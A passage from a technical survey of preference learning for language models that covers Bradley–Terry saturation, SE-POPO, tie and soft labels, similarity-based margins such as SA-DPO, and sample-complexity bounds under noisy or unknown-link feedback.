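σ(R)(1 − σ(R)) = 1 / (2 + e^R + e^(−R)).

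With n comparisons, random errors in the labels change the slope of the average loss by about √(d/n). This shifts the loss's minimum by at most about √(d/n) divided by its smallest curvature. The reciprocal of that curvature is 22 for R = 3, 150 for R = 5 and 22,000 for R = 10. For a fixed accuracy, the bound on n grows with the square of this reciprocal, or roughly as e^(2R).

The bound treats every pair as if it had the widest possible gap, R, so it can be far too pessimistic for a dataset of mostly close pairs. But the number of votes needed to measure a gap of R grows exponentially with R under any analysis, so a better method has to avoid relying on such measurements.

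In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid exponential growth in R for online training, in which the policy keeps generating new responses for comparison. Earlier guarantees for that setting all grew exponentially with R, partly, they argue, because of which responses were compared. Suppose the starting model's answer has value 0, the current policy's answer 7 and the best answer 10. Against the starting model's answer, the current policy's answer wins 99.91% of the time and the best answer wins 99.995%, so it would take thousands of votes to tell them apart. When the two are compared directly, the best answer wins 95% of the time.

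Their method, SE-POPO, therefore trains in about R stages. In each stage, one response in every pair comes from the latest policy and the other from a fixed opponent. At the end of the stage the newly trained policy becomes the next opponent. Even a weak opponent allows an improvement of a constant amount per stage, and after enough stages the opponent is good enough that saturation no longer matters. For an error of ε, the method needs on the order of

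dR⁷ / ε²

comparisons, leaving out logarithms. The power of seven is a steep price. It doesn't fall below e^R until R is about 22, though it falls below e^(2R) at about 7.

In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, three rounds of SE-POPO gave a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, compared with 72.4% for repeated DPO. The difference is small, and the tested version of SE-POPO omits part of the objective to save computing time. A separate experiment is more relevant to saturation. After three rounds of DPO, the policy trained on pairs of its own responses beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the policy trained on pairs with one response from the starting model. The policies' average rewards differed substantially despite their similar win rates.

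### Choosing pairs to label

Sun and colleagues assume that annotators' accuracy rises with the reward gap, but they don't specify the shape of the curve. In one worked example, the curve is logistic and two responses to a prompt have independent, normally distributed rewards. Annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly when the standard deviation of those rewards is 1 on the annotators' scale, and 84.3% when the variance is ten times larger. Increasing annotators' sensitivity has the same effect as increasing the spread of rewards, because accuracy depends only on the product of the two.

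One way to widen the gaps is to compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that this raises average accuracy for a broad class of reward distributions, provided that accuracy rises ever more slowly as the gap grows. But in their analysis of neural reward models, they conclude that pairs should be relatively close in reward, because the error in a reward difference equals the error in the predicted probability divided by roughly σ(1 − σ). The table above shows when each recommendation applies. In the first example, gaps have a standard deviation of 1.4, below the best value for learning the scale, so wider gaps help. In the second, the standard deviation is 4.5 and many pairs are already saturated, so closer pairs help.

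They also question whether a reward model needs calibrated gaps, since picking the best of several responses requires only the right order. Instead of using Bradley–Terry, they train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, and use its output as the score. But their guarantee that the model learns the right order requires it to match nearly all the annotations. If annotators are right 67.5% of the time, no model can match more than 67.5% of new labels on average, so the guarantee does not cover their first example.

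### What preference data identify

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming that true values exist. A dataset of winners and losers determines how often each response wins in each pair it contains. A score function can reproduce those win rates under the Bradley–Terry link only if each response can be given a single number such that the odds for every pair are the ratio of its two responses' numbers.

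One way to satisfy this is to draw winners and losers independently from two separate sources. The fitted score is then

r(x, y) = ln( probability of y among winners / probability of y among losers ).

Developers sometimes build preference datasets by taking every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. A response that the strong model writes three times as often as the weak one gets a score of ln 3, or about 1.1. A near tie means that both models are about equally likely to write the text, so a score difference doesn't measure how hard it is for a judge to tell two responses apart.

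When no score function fits, the fitted scores depend on how often each pair appears, as with cyclic preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted win rates. This divergence puts little weight on the order of close pairs. If the true win rate is 52.5% and the model predicts 47.5%, the order is wrong but the divergence is only 0.005. Predicting 90% when the true rate is 95% gets the order right but gives a divergence of 0.017, over three times as large. A reward model can therefore have a nearly optimal loss and still misorder many near ties.

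### Discarding close pairs or changing their loss

The next table compares the losses that different treatments assign to a close pair. As before, t is the score difference in favour of the labelled winner. The table omits constants that don't affect training.

| Treatment | Loss on the pair | Difference with the smallest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | −ln σ(t) | none: the loss falls as t grows |
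| Discard the pair | 0 | any |
| Tie label with threshold α | −ln σ(t − α) − ln σ(−t − α) | 0 |
| Soft label of 55% | −0.55 ln σ(t) − 0.45 ln σ(−t) | 0.20 |
| Required margin m | −ln σ(t − m) | none: the loss falls as t grows |

Developers often discard pairs whose responses are close in quality. Llama 3's developers, for example, trained with DPO only on pairs whose winner was rated "better" or "significantly better". In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping such pairs. For each sentence, they had a model produce 32 translations and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. When they added the tied pairs to DPO's training data with ordinary labels, translations got worse at nearly every distance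 from the starting model. The same happened in a summarisation task where ties made up only about 15% of the pairs.

Chen, Yang and colleagues then replaced the Bradley–Terry link with two older models that allow ties. In Rao and Kupper's model (1967), a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold α, so an item whose score is higher by t wins with probability σ(t − α) and loses with probability σ(−t − α). In Davidson's model (1970), the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Under either model, training on a tie pulls the two scores together. The researchers set the parameters so that equal items tie half the time, which gives α = ln 3 in Rao and Kupper's model. With these losses, adding tied pairs no longer harmed performance, and the policy stayed closer to the starting model. Since the main benefit was avoiding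 harm, these results are a weak reason to pay annotators to label more ties.

In principle, tie labels hold more information than that result suggests. If α is known to be ln 3, an answer from Rao and Kupper's judge carries 0.281 units of Fisher information about the gap at an exact tie, compared with 0.25 for a forced choice. At a gap of 3, it carries 0.113 instead of 0.045. The judge declares a tie on 11% of pairs with that gap, while a forced choice produces an upset on only 5%, so ties better indicate the size of the gap. This gain depends on annotators keeping a stable threshold for declaring a tie, but their tie rates vary widely.

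### Soft labels and continuous scores

A soft label replaces "y won" with a probability, such as the share of annotators who preferred y. The score difference that minimizes the pair's loss is then finite, so a single vote can't drive the scores apart without limit. Vote shares add no information beyond the votes themselves, because entering each vote separately produces the same total loss. A judge's reported confidence can add information if it falls when the two responses are nearly tied.

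Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, have a language model score each solution to a problem between 0 and 1. With K solutions to each of N problems, they prove that learning the order takes on the order of NK² log K comparisons but only NK scores. For K = 8, they estimate a theoretical reduction of about 24-fold. This result assumes that the scores are noiseless and that the pairs are not actively chosen. An algorithm that chose its pairs could sort K solutions with on the order of K log K noiseless comparisons, so scoring would reduce the number of queries only by a factor of about log K.

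The training data deliberately include some close pairs so that the policy learns from small improvements in execution. In the second of two phases, a quarter of the pairs differ by less than 0.15 in score. Across seven models, the share of problems on which the policy chose the best solution strategy rose from 35–46% to 68–78%. The method also changes how solutions are generated, repaired and paired, so this improvement can't be attributed to the continuous scores alone.

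### Margins that vary with the pair

Instead of weakening the label on a close pair, one can require the model to score the winner above the loser by a margin m. Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that without a margin, a nearly optimal loss does not guarantee the right order. Their counterexample has a single pair with a fixed label and a set of possible models that all score the two responses within, for example, 0.01 of each other. A model with equal scores has a loss of 0.693, almost the same as the best model's 0.688, but only the best model ranks the pair correctly. The problem comes from using models that can barely separate the two responses, and it would arise even with a perfect judge because the label in this example has no noise.

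A fixed margin forces the model to separate near-identical responses as much as very different ones. Mohri and Zhong therefore propose SA-DPO, which makes the margin proportional to the distance between the responses, measured for example between their embeddings. On the UltraFeedback dataset, SA-DPO correctly ranked 70.0% of the fifth of pairs with the most similar responses, compared with 65.0% for SimPO, which uses a fixed margin, and 59.0% for DPO. On pairs with clearly distinct responses, SA-DPO scored 79.0%, SimPO 78.0% and DPO 76.6%. An automatic judge preferred the SA-DPO policy's responses to the DPO policy's 58.5% of the time.

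It is less clear that the varying margin explains these gains. On 100 pairs of near-identical responses, DPO stopped at a loss of 0.17 and SA-DPO reached 0.003, which Mohri and Zhong present as stable convergence. But those losses correspond to score differences of about 1.7 and 6.3, so SA-DPO separated the near-identical responses much further than DPO did, which the smaller margin was supposed to prevent.

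Similarity is also an unreliable guide to the gap in value. Two correct proofs may be equally good but use very different methods, and SA-DPO would set a large margin between them. Two versions of a program may differ by one character, yet only one of them runs. Mohri and Zhong mention the option of making the margin proportional to the gap in a trusted reward model's scores. This would follow the gap in value more closely, but it requires having a trusted reward model.

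*ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses the model to define close pairs, counting a pair as close if the model assigns similar probabilities to the two responses. On such pairs, DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one. For instance, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Razin and colleagues had found that removing pairs with similar responses reduces this effect. *ComPO* instead keeps the similar pairs and trains on them with a random search, using DPO for the rest. The search tries small changes to the parameters and favours directions that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. This addresses the side effect, but the method still treats every label as correct, so it does not protect against an annotator who guessed.

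### Guarantees for policies trained on noisy labels

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, bound the error of DPO and related methods under two kinds of noise. In the first, a fixed share of labels is flipped at random. In the second, labels follow a logistic link on the true reward gap. Their model of the data is simple: prompts form two clusters in the policy's d-dimensional internal representation, and each cluster has its own preferred response. Let g measure how tightly the prompts cluster. If the clusters are far enough apart and the share of wrong labels is below

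1/2 − C · ((2 + g)/g) · √(ln N / N)

for N training pairs and some constant C, then after a limited amount of training the policy misorders at most a share of order

exp( −dg² / (5(2 + g)) )

of new pairs. The noise rate doesn't appear in the second formula. It matters only for whether the first condition holds. With g = 0.2 and C = 1, the condition allows about 17% wrong labels for 10,000 pairs and 46% for a million.

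Im and Li extend their result to gap-dependent noise, with small corrections, by substituting the error rate at the smallest gap that a typical prompt can have. This works only if that smallest gap is positive. The separation of the clusters in effect supplies a uniform margin, so the theorem has little bearing on data with many real near ties. Their measurements on statements used to test models' personalities show tight clusters, but open-ended responses to varied prompts may look quite different.

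### When nobody knows the link

Both DPO and reward-model training assume a particular link. Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Sign-SZPO*, drop this assumption for reinforcement learning, where a policy produces whole sequences of actions, called trajectories. They require only that the link is smooth and increasing, treats the two options symmetrically and has a positive slope γ at the tie. Each round of their method has three steps:

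1. Change the policy's d parameters by a small random amount.
2. Ask the judge N times to compare a batch of D trajectories from the old policy with a batch from the new one.
3. Take the majority verdict and move the parameters in the random direction if the new policy won, or in the opposite direction if it lost.

The batches are necessary because a judge compares trajectories, not policies. Suppose one policy always earns a return of 20, while another earns 21 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The second has the lower average, 18.9. But a logistic judge who sees one trajectory from each policy prefers the one from the second about 66% of the time, because a return of 0 loses only one comparison, however large the gap. Averaging over a large batch brings the judge's comparison closer to one of average returns.

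Up to logarithms, Zhang and Ying's bound on the average gradient length after T rounds is of order

√d · ( √(H/T) + 1/(√γ · N^(1/4)) + √H / D^(1/4) ),

where H is the largest possible return. To bring it down to ε, T must be of order Hd/ε² and N of order d²/(γ²ε⁴). The total is Hd³/(γ²ε⁶) verdicts, which matches the growth in dimension and accuracy calculated earlier for accept-or-reject search with majority votes. Not knowing the link therefore does not worsen these powers.

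The batch size D is a greater obstacle in practice. It must be of order H²d²/ε⁴, which for d = 10, H = 1 and ε = 0.1 is a million trajectories per batch, up to constants. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge the average of a large batch accurately. Their experiments used simulated judges, some of which followed a linear link instead of a logistic one. With those judges, the method could compare favourably with methods that assume Bradley–Terry. They present this result as a proof of concept.
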